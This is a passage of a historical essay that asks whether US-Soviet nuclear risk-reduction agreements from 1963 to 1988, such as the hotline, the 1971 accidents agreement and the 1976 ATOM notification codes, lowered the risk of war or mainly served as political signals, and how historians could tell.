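# Did Cold War nuclear risk-reduction agreements reduce risk, or mainly send political signals?

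## The agreements and the argument about them

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements meant to prevent an unintended nuclear war. The agreements set up communication lines, required each government to tell the other about certain accidents and missile launches, and committed both to restraint. Unlike the separate arms control treaties, they did not limit or remove any weapons. The five core agreements covered the hotline (1963), nuclear accidents (1971), the prevention of nuclear war (1973), risk reduction centers (1987) and the announcement of missile launches (1988).

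Most of these agreements outlived the Soviet Union. *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* (Russia Matters) listed the first four as still in force in January 2020. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023) reports that Washington and Moscow both committed to keep announcing launches under the fifth even after Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023. Scholars and officials still disagree about whether any of the agreements lowered the danger of war.

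### Why both governments feared a war that neither had chosen

An inadvertent war is one that neither side decided on beforehand and that results from an accident, a misreading or a loss of control. By the early 1960s, many in Washington thought a nuclear war was most likely to begin this way. As Miller (2020) reconstructs their reasoning in *Nuclear Hotlines*, a nuclear exchange would be so destructive that no government would start one on purpose, which left accident, misperception and miscommunication as the main routes to catastrophe. In a paper submitted to an international disarmament committee in December 1962, the United States warned that "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could raise the risk of war, especially in a crisis, when officials have to judge quickly and tend to assume the worst.

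The weapons made this worse. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast needs much less. Both countries built radars and satellites to detect an attack during that flight. Both also aimed missiles at the other side's missiles and command posts, so a leader who waited for the first explosions might have fewer forces left to answer with. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, senior officials in both capitals put great emphasis on being able to launch promptly on warning, and both governments had invested heavily in it. Under such a policy, leaders could have to decide for or against nuclear war based on a warning system's report and a few minutes of discussion.

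Warning systems can produce false alarms, which are reports of attack when no attack is under way. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet system reported five missiles coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues from such cases in *Reducing Risk Nuclear War* (2016) that keeping missiles ready for immediate launch raises the chance of a mistaken launch, and that a political crisis raises it further because tempers are shorter and there is less time to decide. Real events can also be misread. A test missile rises from its launch site much as an armed one does, and a weapon that explodes by accident may at first look like the start of an attack.

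Allies were another source of danger. Miller points out that leaders later used the hotline mostly during wars between other countries, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides and each worried about being dragged in.

The two governments feared somewhat different things. In the early 1980s, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, American advocates of new measures worried about misinterpretation and third parties, while Soviet leaders worried about growing American power and a direct conflict with the United States. A message explaining that a launch is only a test helps a government that fears a mistake, but it helps much less if the government fears a planned attack, because an attacker would have good reason to send the same message.

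### The five agreements

Two of the five agreements, those of 1971 and 1988, include reporting requirements. The 1963 and 1987 agreements mainly create channels for messages. The 1973 agreement consists almost entirely of pledges about conduct.

**The hotline (1963).** The hotline is a direct text link between Washington and Moscow, meant for the two leaders. *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, traces the discussions to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack, and notes that drafts of a general disarmament treaty in early 1962 already provided for rapid communication between heads of state. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, finally led to an agreement. During the crisis, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev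 took many hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast a reply over Radio Moscow because that was faster than diplomatic channels. The United States proposed a link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. The line opened on 30 August.

The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters and later moved to satellite links, fax and, in 2008, a computer network with email. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) reserved it for "use in time of emergency" and made each government responsible for delivering incoming messages promptly to its own leader. The arrangement set no rules for when a leader should write or what to disclose. Kennedy (1963) described it as a "limited but practical step forward".

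**The 1971 accidents agreement.** The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington on 30 September 1971, together with an agreement to add satellites to the hotline. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons that had begun in 1969. The accidents agreement introduced duties of notification. A notification is a message from one government to another about an event or a planned action, whether required by an agreement or voluntary. According to the U.S. Department of State's account of the agreement, the duties cover certain nuclear accidents, certain alarming signals in warning systems and some missile launches, and the hotline is the main channel for urgent messages. A 1972 conference paper from IAI, the Italian institute of international affairs, called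 the two accords "essentially technical and subsidiary" and remarked that the governments could have concluded them without the arms talks.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* in Washington on 22 June 1973. The parties agree to avoid military confrontations and to refrain from using or threatening force where this might endanger international peace. The agreement names no event that either government must report. The closest it comes to a concrete duty is a promise to begin "urgent consultations" whenever relations between the parties, or with other countries, appear to carry a risk of nuclear war.

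Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, openly acknowledged that the document required little. When asked why it was not a treaty, which would have needed Senate approval, he said it did "not involve any particular positive actions that the United States has to take" (Kissinger, 1973, *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*). One reporter suggested that the two powers had merely agreed on the desirability of motherhood. Kissinger disagreed, saying that putting restraint and a willingness to consult in writing was a major step for two countries whose confrontations had filled the whole postwar period.

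A reporter also raised a practical problem with pledges that day. The Soviet Union had presumably thought that invading Czechoslovakia did not endanger international peace, the reporter said, and the United States had presumably thought the same about North Vietnam. The reporter asked whether this left a huge loophole. Kissinger replied that a signatory looking for an excuse to go to war would find one, and that other countries' reactions also determine what endangers peace. His answer was fair, but he conceded the reporter's point. An outsider with access to the archives can find out whether and when a government sent a required notification, but the two signatories could disagree indefinitely about whether a government showed restraint.

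**The risk reduction centers (1987).** The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notifications around the clock. The idea came more from the US Congress than from the White House. In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers that would watch for possible nuclear incidents day and night, keep the two sides in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism and host talks about nuclear doctrine. Arms negotiations had stalled when Blechman and Krepon (1986) argued for permanent institutions in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The two countries' foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The centers opened on 1 April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense.

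The centers they built were much narrower in scope than the senators' plan. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance states in *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the centers have no crisis management role and do not replace the hotline, which is reserved for heads of government. The original list of notifications had two entries, both missile launch notices that the parties already owed each other, one under the 1971 accidents agreement and the other under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. So the 1987 agreement added a dedicated channel and staff to run it, but hardly any new duty to disclose. It also let either side send additional messages as a gesture of good will.

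The same two ministers signed the launch notification agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988, and this one did add a duty. Under the 1971 agreement, a government had to announce a missile launch only if the missile would leave its own territory in the direction of the other country. The 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous areas at sea, but the warnings did not have to identify the danger as a missile. According to the U.S. Department of State's account of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the new agreement closed these gaps by requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a submarine launch, the notice had to name only a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, so submarines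 kept most of their secrecy. The negotiators had drafted similar language for a larger treaty on strategic arms, and according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988), the United States proposed in mid-May to separate it out. The ministers signed about two weeks later, in time for the Moscow summit. People who think these agreements were useful can cite the new notice requirement, though the timing also supports the view that they were for show.

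### The rival positions

People who argue about whether the agreements worked are often discussing different agreements. Much of the writing is about the hotline, some is about the centers, and some of the harshest criticism is about arms control in general. A person could believe both that launch notices prevent mistakes and that the 1973 agreement did nothing.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the agreements lowered risk, at least in the case of the centers, which they judge "effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculations or misunderstandings". They also admit that there is little public evidence of causation. Rose Gottemoeller led the American side in negotiating New START, the 2010 arms treaty whose notifications ran through these centers, so the judgment is informed but not detached. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) makes a similar case for launch notices, ranking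 them among the most important risk-reduction tools available today. Miller defends the hotline more cautiously, as an "insurance policy" that can be worth having even if it is never needed. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines as a possible cause for philanthropists, accepts the theory behind them but finds "high uncertainty about their effectiveness and little empirical evidence".

The main rival view is that the agreements were mostly political signals, meant to tell rivals, allies or voters something, whatever their practical effect. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that since 1962 governments have valued hotlines increasingly "for the prestige they bring" and less for their usefulness in a crisis. American officials suspected Moscow of something similar over the 1973 agreement. When Soviet diplomats began inviting other countries to join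 it, Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, warned Kissinger in a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that such moves "could be designed to isolate Peking". This is good evidence about motives, but it does not settle whether the agreements worked, because a government can sign for prestige and still send the notices it has promised.

A harsher view is that the agreements did damage. Critics fear a lulling effect, in which an agreement leads a public or a government to relax its defenses without good reason. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) comes close to this position, and its foreword describes agreements as "oversold to the public and unwary officials". That criticism is of American arms control as a whole, though, and one would need a further argument to show that a duty to announce missile tests ever lulled anyone.

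The remaining position is that the agreements were supposed to reduce risk through politics, so signaling and risk reduction are not alternatives. Kissinger said on the day of the signing that the purpose of the 1973 agreement was "to legalize, to symbolize, and to bring about restraint", which suggests that he saw the symbolism as part of how it would work. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, takes a related view of arms control as one tool in a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance that might lead to war.

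Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, develop the idea furthest. They note that by the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it, so speed cannot be the whole explanation. They argue that the hotline "conveys a symbolic message of trust when it is used". In their account, a leader who chooses this private channel invites the other to act, for the length of the crisis, as if the two trusted each other, and this makes the messages easier to believe.

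Their evidence comes from two Middle East wars, in 1967 and 1973. Washington and Moscow managed both crises, so the comparison includes no case in which the symbol failed. Their account of Soviet behavior often relies on Western sources because Soviet documents were scarce. Miller takes a less favorable view of the 1967 hotline messages. These included reassurances from President Lyndon Johnson, but also a threat of military action from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

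## How a notification agreement could prevent a war, and how one would know

Scholars disagree about whether hotline messages calmed the 1967 crisis, partly because "reducing the risk of war" can mean several things. A message might correct a mistake, or signing an agreement might make two governments less hostile, and a historian would look for those effects in different documents. A notification agreement could reduce the risk of war in at least five ways, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

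### Five routes to a lower risk

A notification agreement could prevent a war most directly through a timely message that corrects a misreading. If a weapon explodes by accident and the other side's sensors detect it, the government responsible has to find out what happened, decide to admit it and send word before the other side's leaders act. Those leaders then have to receive the message and believe it. All of this may have to happen within minutes.

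If a notification prevented a war, the sender's files should contain a time-stamped message, and the recipient's files should show alarm beforehand and changed orders, or at least relief, afterwards. The recipient's files matter more and are harder to get. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert and used the risk reduction centers to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite this as a case of the channel preventing miscommunication, and note that President Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush. They do not report whether Russian commanders had been worried before the message arrived, so the episode shows that the channel worked but not that the message changed anyone's mind.

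The absence of a message is also ambiguous. It may mean that no accident or alarm occurred, or that one did and the responsible government kept silent, in which case the agreement failed in the kind of situation its negotiators had in mind.

Advance notice works earlier, by preventing the alarm. A radar operator who knows that a test missile will leave a certain area on a certain day can match the launch to the notice. The files would then contain a notice, a launch and no alarm, but they would contain the same things if the launch would not have worried anyone even without notice. Comparing announced and unannounced launches is more informative. If the unannounced ones caused alarms more often, the notices probably helped. Otherwise, they made little difference.

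In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry about a coming research rocket, but the notice never reached the defense ministry. Russian warning crews detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian risk reduction center would have averted the scare. That seems plausible, since Norway had supplied the information and only its delivery inside Moscow failed. It also means that a government can comply fully with a duty to notify without preventing an alarm.

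Routine contact could also help prevent a war, but more slowly. The staff of the two centers test their line every two hours and exchange messages in agreed formats, so an unusual message over that line is more likely to look authentic. But only a history of accurate notices gives officials a reason to believe its contents. Evidence of this effect would be a memo or interview in which officials said that earlier dealings made them more willing to accept a message during a crisis. Message counts are not enough, because they show only that people used the line. If officials in a crisis ignored the channel or disbelieved what came over it, routine contact had not produced the credibility that its defenders expect.

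The duty to notify might also push a government to improve its own safeguards, since having to report an accident to a rival would give it a reason to prevent accidents and a need to detect them quickly. The evidence would be entirely domestic: new orders, equipment or training that date from after the signing and are linked to the agreement in government records. Without such a link, the government probably made the improvements for other reasons.

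Safeguards of this kind may matter a good deal. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how various policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert thought the risk would fall by 20% if every nuclear-armed state reviewed its own systems for ways that accidents or false alarms could lead to nuclear use. The median superforecaster said 10%. But a government can order such a review without an agreement, and some respondents pointed out that nuclear-armed states already conduct them.

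Finally, signing an agreement might itself ease hostility. If it did, one would expect fewer threats and lower alert levels in the following months, and private assessments in which officials revised their view of the rival's intentions. A quick return to confrontation would be evidence against this effect. Wan's *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?* recounts that the leaders of the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and announced a special regime of duty for its nuclear forces. The joint statement was not a notification agreement, so it is most comparable to the pledges of 1973. When Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters, a summit between adversaries did not change the median respondent's estimate of the risk.

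### Why years of peace prove little

The two superpowers never fought a nuclear war after signing the agreements, but statistically this is very weak evidence that the agreements helped prevent one.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year without an agreement, and that a working agreement would halve it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through 20 years without a nuclear war is about 82% (0.99²⁰) if the agreement does nothing and about 90% (0.995²⁰) if it works. Twenty years without a nuclear war are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with a working agreement as with a useless one.

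*What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2018) applies Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to the probability of nuclear war. To apply the rule to the agreement, one multiplies the starting odds that it worked by the ratio of the probability of the evidence if it worked to the probability of the same evidence if it did nothing. A person who started at even odds would be about 52.5% confident that the agreement worked after 20 peaceful years. Reaching odds of ten to one would take more than 450 peaceful years.

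Halving the total risk is also a generous assumption, since these agreements address only some of the ways a war could start. If inadvertent war made up a fifth of the risk and an agreement halved that part, the annual risk would fall from 1% to 0.9%. Twenty years of peace would then be only 1.02 times as likely as without the agreement.

The example assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it surely varied. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. If he is even roughly right, the risk in a given period depends much more on whether there was a crisis like that one than on whether a notification agreement was in force. Scouras, in *Reflections*, is similarly skeptical of long-range estimates because, he argues, the world changes too fast to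 project a steady annual risk over many years.

### The missing comparison

Knowing what an agreement achieved requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, and several features of the Cold War make it hard to reconstruct.

Much of the evidence is secret or was secret for decades. According to Hellman, Americans learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons in 1962, and only in 2002 that a Soviet submarine captain had reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that US intelligence agencies did not thoroughly examine the Soviet fears of 1983 until 1990, in a study declassified in 2015. Vice reports 43 to 255 false alarm events a year between 1977 and 1983, but most of the data is classified. If neither government sent a message about any of these alarms, the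 agreements may have been useless, or warning crews may have resolved nearly all of the alarms before a message could have helped. One would need the crews' records to tell which explanation is right.

A crisis that never developed may leave no record. Kamel, in *Presenting our prediction partnerships at PAX sapiens*, describes a similar problem for forecasters, whose work succeeds when the crisis they warn about never comes. Supporters of the agreements can fairly say that some of the benefits are invisible, but they cannot treat the lack of a record as evidence that an agreement worked, because then no record could count against it.

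The timing of the agreements also makes their effects hard to isolate. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to start expert talks on the risk reduction centers, and the negotiations ran alongside talks on much larger arms treaties. Relations were already improving when the centers opened, so the calm that followed may have had the same cause as the centers. Agreements also tend to follow scares, as the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. The year after an unusually dangerous one will probably be calmer with or without an agreement, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the difference to the agreement.

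Governments might also have sent the same information without an agreement. After Russia suspended the New START treaty in February 2023, the United States kept sending the treaty's notifications voluntarily until June, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. An agreement's effect is therefore only the difference between the required message and what would have happened without it, which could be silence, a voluntary message, or a call from an ambassador an hour later.

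Miller's comparison of the hotline to an insurance policy answers the objection that governments rarely use such channels. If an emergency that calls for a special channel has a 2% chance of occurring each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 years will pass without one. Lack of use over those years would then be no reason to close the channel. This defense does not excuse a government that left the channel idle during an emergency. It also assumes that the channel requires little spending on staff and equipment and creates little false confidence.

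### What research on nuclear risk can measure

The US Congress ordered a study of whether analysts can measure these risks. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), sorts the ways a nuclear war could begin into seven classes: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. Notification agreements apply mostly to the accidental and misinformed ones, and perhaps to unauthorized launches.

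The National Academies committee concluded that past cases are too rare to support an empirical estimate of the overall probability. It also warned that a figure for the overall risk would be so uncertain that it "may have little or no policy relevance". But it thought that near misses and false alerts provide some statistical information, and that government readers would often find a comparison of options more useful than an absolute number.

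Comparing the risk of war with and without an agreement is easier than estimating the risk itself. Take one path to war, in which a warning system mistakenly reports an attack, nobody corrects the report before it reaches the leaders, and the leaders order a launch. The annual risk from this path is roughly the number of false reports a year, times the chance that a report goes uncorrected, times the chance that the leaders then launch. Nobody knows the last number, but if a notification agreement halves the share of false reports that go uncorrected, it halves the risk from this path whatever that number is. Researchers can therefore study how an agreement affected the correction of false reports without first settling how close the world came to war.

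Hellman recommends this kind of step-by-step analysis and illustrates it with the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so a count of fatal accidents made it look perfectly safe. But its tires failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash also began with a tire failure and a punctured tank, so an analyst who studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger in advance. Similarly, analysts can study a false alarm that went no further to learn whether a message would have arrived in time.

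Hellman also uses near misses to estimate the risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year, but the method is much weaker here because experts often disagree about how close an incident came to war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, identified 14 routes to war and collected 60 historical incidents, but declined to give any probabilities for this reason. By some accounts, for example, the captain of the submarine in 1962 was never close to firing. Even people who managed the same crisis can disagree widely about the risk. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at no more than one in 100.

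Asking today's experts does not solve the problem. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts estimated the chance of each step of escalation in a set of imaginary crises. For one scenario involving China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. They agreed more on which steps were most worth preventing, and the results suggested that preventing nuclear alerts early in a crisis was promising and neglected. But the practical measures they proposed had little to do with their own estimates. People may favor a policy for reasons unrelated to how much risk they think it removes.

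The same caution applies to the best survey evidence in favor of communication. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states ranked as the most effective of six general policies. The median expert expected it to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. Doubters argued that some states had left existing hotlines unused and that a government could use the network to spread misinformation. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies overall. The proposed network is much more ambitious than any Cold War agreement, so these estimates do not apply to the agreements of 1971 to 1988.

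The survey is more useful on whether such a measure helps or harms. Scouras warns that analysts often do not know this for many proposals, such as cutting arsenals. For the crisis network, 89% of the experts expected a lower risk, 11% expected no change and none expected a higher one. *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, on OUPblog, calls nuclear risk reduction as a general program a false promise but does not object to specific measures. The serious disagreement about a launch notice or a message line is over how much it helps and whether it has drawbacks elsewhere.

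### Tests for the historical record

No test can recover the total risk of war in 1970 or 1990. The following questions are narrower, and documents or testimony can at least partly answer them:

- Did an event occur that the agreement covered, and did the responsible government send a message? An unused agreement is a failure only if there was an occasion to use it.
- Did the message arrive before the other side had made its decision, and did it reach the people making it?
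- Is there evidence from the receiving side that the message changed what officials believed or did? A sender's claim that it helped is much weaker evidence.
- Would the same information have arrived about as quickly without the agreement?
- If safeguards or relations improved, did the improvement come after the signing, and did the people responsible connect it to the agreement?
- What did the agreement cost, including any defenses that a government relaxed because of it?

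## What the 1971 agreement required, and when

To judge whether a government wrongly stayed silent, one has to know which events it had promised to report. The 1971 accidents agreement has nine short articles and defines none of its terms. According to the U.S. Department of State, it grew out of a special working group under the two delegations to the arms talks. That group looked at how to exchange information after a nuclear incident, while a parallel group worked on improving the hotline.

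### The duties, article by article

In Article 1, each government promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. A government that thought its safeguards were good enough could comply without changing anything, and it did not have to describe them to the other side.

Article 2 requires the governments to notify each other "immediately" of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also try at once to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. Article 1 covers only weapons under a government's own control, but the duty to notify in Article 2 has no such limit. Read literally, it would also apply to an unexplained explosion of a third country's weapon.

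Article 3 requires a government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The notice therefore goes to the government it may suspect of causing the event. Again, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

The wording of Article 3 fits some false alarms better than others. In October 1979, a US Air Force radar in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The object was real, but the warning system had failed to identify it. The following month, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command,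 according to the Arms Control Association. A lawyer could argue that Article 3 did not apply in that case because there was no object, though the officers watching the screens could not have known that at the time.

Article 4 requires each government to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country. This is the only reporting duty that does not depend on a risk of war, so a government had to announce such a launch even if it was sure that nobody would misread it. But the article does not say how far in advance the notice must be given or what it must contain. A vague message an hour before the launch would have met the requirement, which is one reason the two governments wrote the more exact launch agreement of 1988.

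Article 5 covers other "unexplained nuclear incidents". Each government must act so that the other is less likely to misinterpret its actions. Each "may" also send or request information when it thinks the danger of war warrants this, but the article does not oblige the other to answer.

The remaining articles are procedural. Article 6 makes the hotline the primary channel for urgent messages and allows any channel for other messages. Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed", so either government could decline them. The agreement took effect on signature and has no end date.

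### Who judged the danger

The biggest weakness of Articles 2 and 3 is the condition that an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The agreement does not name anyone to decide whether an event meets this condition, so the decision falls to whichever government knows about the event. Often that government would be embarrassed to disclose it.

Suppose a warning crew sees what look like incoming missiles and takes six minutes to find that a fault caused the warning. During those six minutes the event could clearly lead to war, so the duty to report it applies, but everyone involved is busy finding out whether an attack is under way. Once they know there is no attack, they can argue in good faith that the risk has passed and there is nothing left to report. It may well be better to read the duty as still requiring the government to send a message, because the event did create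 a risk, however briefly, but nobody had the authority to impose that reading.

It made sense to put some condition on the duty to report false alarms. Warning systems raised so many that reporting every one would have filled the hotline with trivial messages and told each government a good deal about the flaws in the other's radars. The negotiators made the duty depend on a government's own judgment, though they could have chosen a trigger that left less room for it, such as any alarm that led a government to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces.

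The nine articles give neither government a way to check the other's reporting, and they set no penalty for failing to report. A government that concealed a missile launch or nuclear explosion still ran some risk of getting caught, because satellites can detect both and seismographs can also detect explosions. The lack of verification matters more for a false alarm inside a command post, which is much easier to hide. Unless forces visibly moved in response, the other government would probably never learn that it should have received a message.

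From December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could raise complaints about the 1971 accidents agreement in the Standing Consultative Commission. This joint body met in Geneva and dealt with how the two countries carried out that agreement and the arms treaties of 1972. CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes it as a forum for compliance questions, with private proceedings and at least two sessions a year. The commission could discuss a suspected breach but not punish one, and a government could raise an unreported accident there only if it had found out about it.

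### The secret protocol of 1976

The commission worked first on the arms treaties, and in June 1974 it completed procedures for dismantling and replacing weapons. By May 1976 it had also taken up the accidents agreement. On 30 September 1976, exactly five years after that agreement was signed, the American and Soviet commissioners signed a protocol on how to send the agreement's urgent notifications. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977.

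Few people knew about the protocol. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* suggests that it may have been entirely secret until the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library released a copy. The text is attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper written for the president's national security adviser around 1977.

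To save time, a government could send the code word ATOM and a three-digit number instead of composing a message. ATOM signaled an immediate notification under the 1971 agreement, and the number identified one of six situations. Each government already held the full text for each number.

| Code | Situation | What the prepared text adds | Closest article of the 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | Details will follow | Article 2 |
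| ATOM 222 | The sender's missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information | Article 3 |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or related communications | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information | Article 3 |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, whose path has left or may leave the sender's territory in a direction open to misreading | Details will follow | No exact match; Article 5 comes nearest |
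| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and might misread the other side's actions | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information | Article 5 |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the other side might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow | Article 5 |

The protocol also changed the governments' obligations to each other. Article 4 of the 1971 agreement covers only planned launches, so it does not cover a test missile that accidentally veers toward another country. ATOM 444 gave the governments a way to report such a missile if it carried no nuclear weapons. A stray missile with a nuclear warhead would presumably have fallen under ATOM 111, though neither text mentions the case.

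More importantly, the protocol created a duty to answer. A government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send the "appropriate information" it had about the matter. After the other three codes, it had to send information only as it thought necessary. The word "appropriate" left plenty of room for an evasive reply, but ignoring a question would now have been a breach, which it was not under the 1971 text.

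The sender could still choose to stay silent. For ATOM 111, 222 and 333, the protocol repeats the condition about a risk of nuclear war. For ATOM 444, the government that launched the missile decides whether the other side might misread the event and whether a notice is warranted. ATOM 555 and 666 also depend on what the sender "deems" warranted.

### Whether a message could arrive in time

According to the Pentagon paper, Washington could get a message of two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. In that time, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command center had to confirm with the White House that the message was authentic and had presidential approval before releasing it. Each side wrote in its own language, and translating an official Soviet message had usually taken about ten minutes, depending on its length and complexity. The U.S. Department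 of Defense did not know how a message got from the Moscow terminal to Brezhnev, but experience indicated that it reached him extremely fast.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much time the codes could save. If Soviet translators also needed ten minutes, which is probably too long for a very short text, an ordinary message about a stray American test missile would take about 15 minutes to reach a Soviet leader in Russian, with five minutes for sending and ten for translation. A coded warning would take five minutes or less because the recipient already has the full text and doesn't need a translation.

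If an intercontinental missile took half an hour to reach its target, the ordinary message would arrive about 15 minutes before it and the code about 25 minutes before. If a missile from a nearby submarine took only 15 minutes, the ordinary message would arrive at the same time as the missile and the code ten minutes earlier. These figures assume that the president approves the message at the moment of launch. Noticing the failure and reaching the president would take more time, which would shorten the warning.

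Asking a question takes longer, because the sender needs a reply. Suppose Washington detects unidentified objects and asks about them in an ordinary message. Washington takes five minutes to send it, and Moscow takes ten to translate it. Moscow then has to find out what is happening and spend five minutes sending its answer, which Washington needs ten minutes to translate. The total is 30 minutes plus Moscow's checking time, longer than the entire flight of an intercontinental missile. Using ATOM 222 would save Moscow's translation time and reduce the total to 20 minutes plus the check. The protocol has no codes for answers. A prepared reply meaning "we have launched nothing" would have saved another ten minutes, and it seems odd that the negotiators did not include one.

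A president who wanted to launch before the incoming missiles landed would have had far less than 30 minutes to decide. According to the Arms Control Association, during an alarm in November 1979, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. At that point, the United States would have had only a few minutes to exchange messages with Moscow.

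Every outgoing hotline message also required authorization from the president, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. Officials who were deciding whether to recommend a nuclear launch would have had to stop and approve ATOM 222.

They might have had reasons not to send ATOM 222. It would tell Moscow that Washington thought it might be under attack, and a Soviet leader could conclude that an American launch was close. On the other hand, a leader who knew he had launched nothing would be better off learning of the mistake while he could still deny launching. We can only guess which consideration would have mattered more in a real alarm, but a cautious adviser could reasonably have preferred to wait another two minutes for better radar data.

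The codes were therefore better suited to reporting one's own mishap than to checking on a suspected attack. A government that has lost control of a test missile knows the facts first, and a single message may be enough. There may also be more time after an isolated explosion, because radar shows no missiles that would force a decision within minutes. But the recipient must still trust the sender's assurance, in ATOM 444, that the missile carries no nuclear weapon, because this cannot be confirmed while the missile is in the air.

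Better equipment could do little to reduce the delays. The White House's *Installation and Operation of the Direct Communications Link* (1985), a presidential directive, describes an upgrade agreed in 1984 that added fax and circuits carrying 4,800 bits per second. At that speed, about 600 characters of plain text a second, a three-sentence message would take about a second to send. Human steps took up nearly all of the remaining time. The directive still required translation of incoming messages and presidential authorization, and it called for a two-person rule at every terminal to prevent accidental release of messages.

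### The understanding of June 1985

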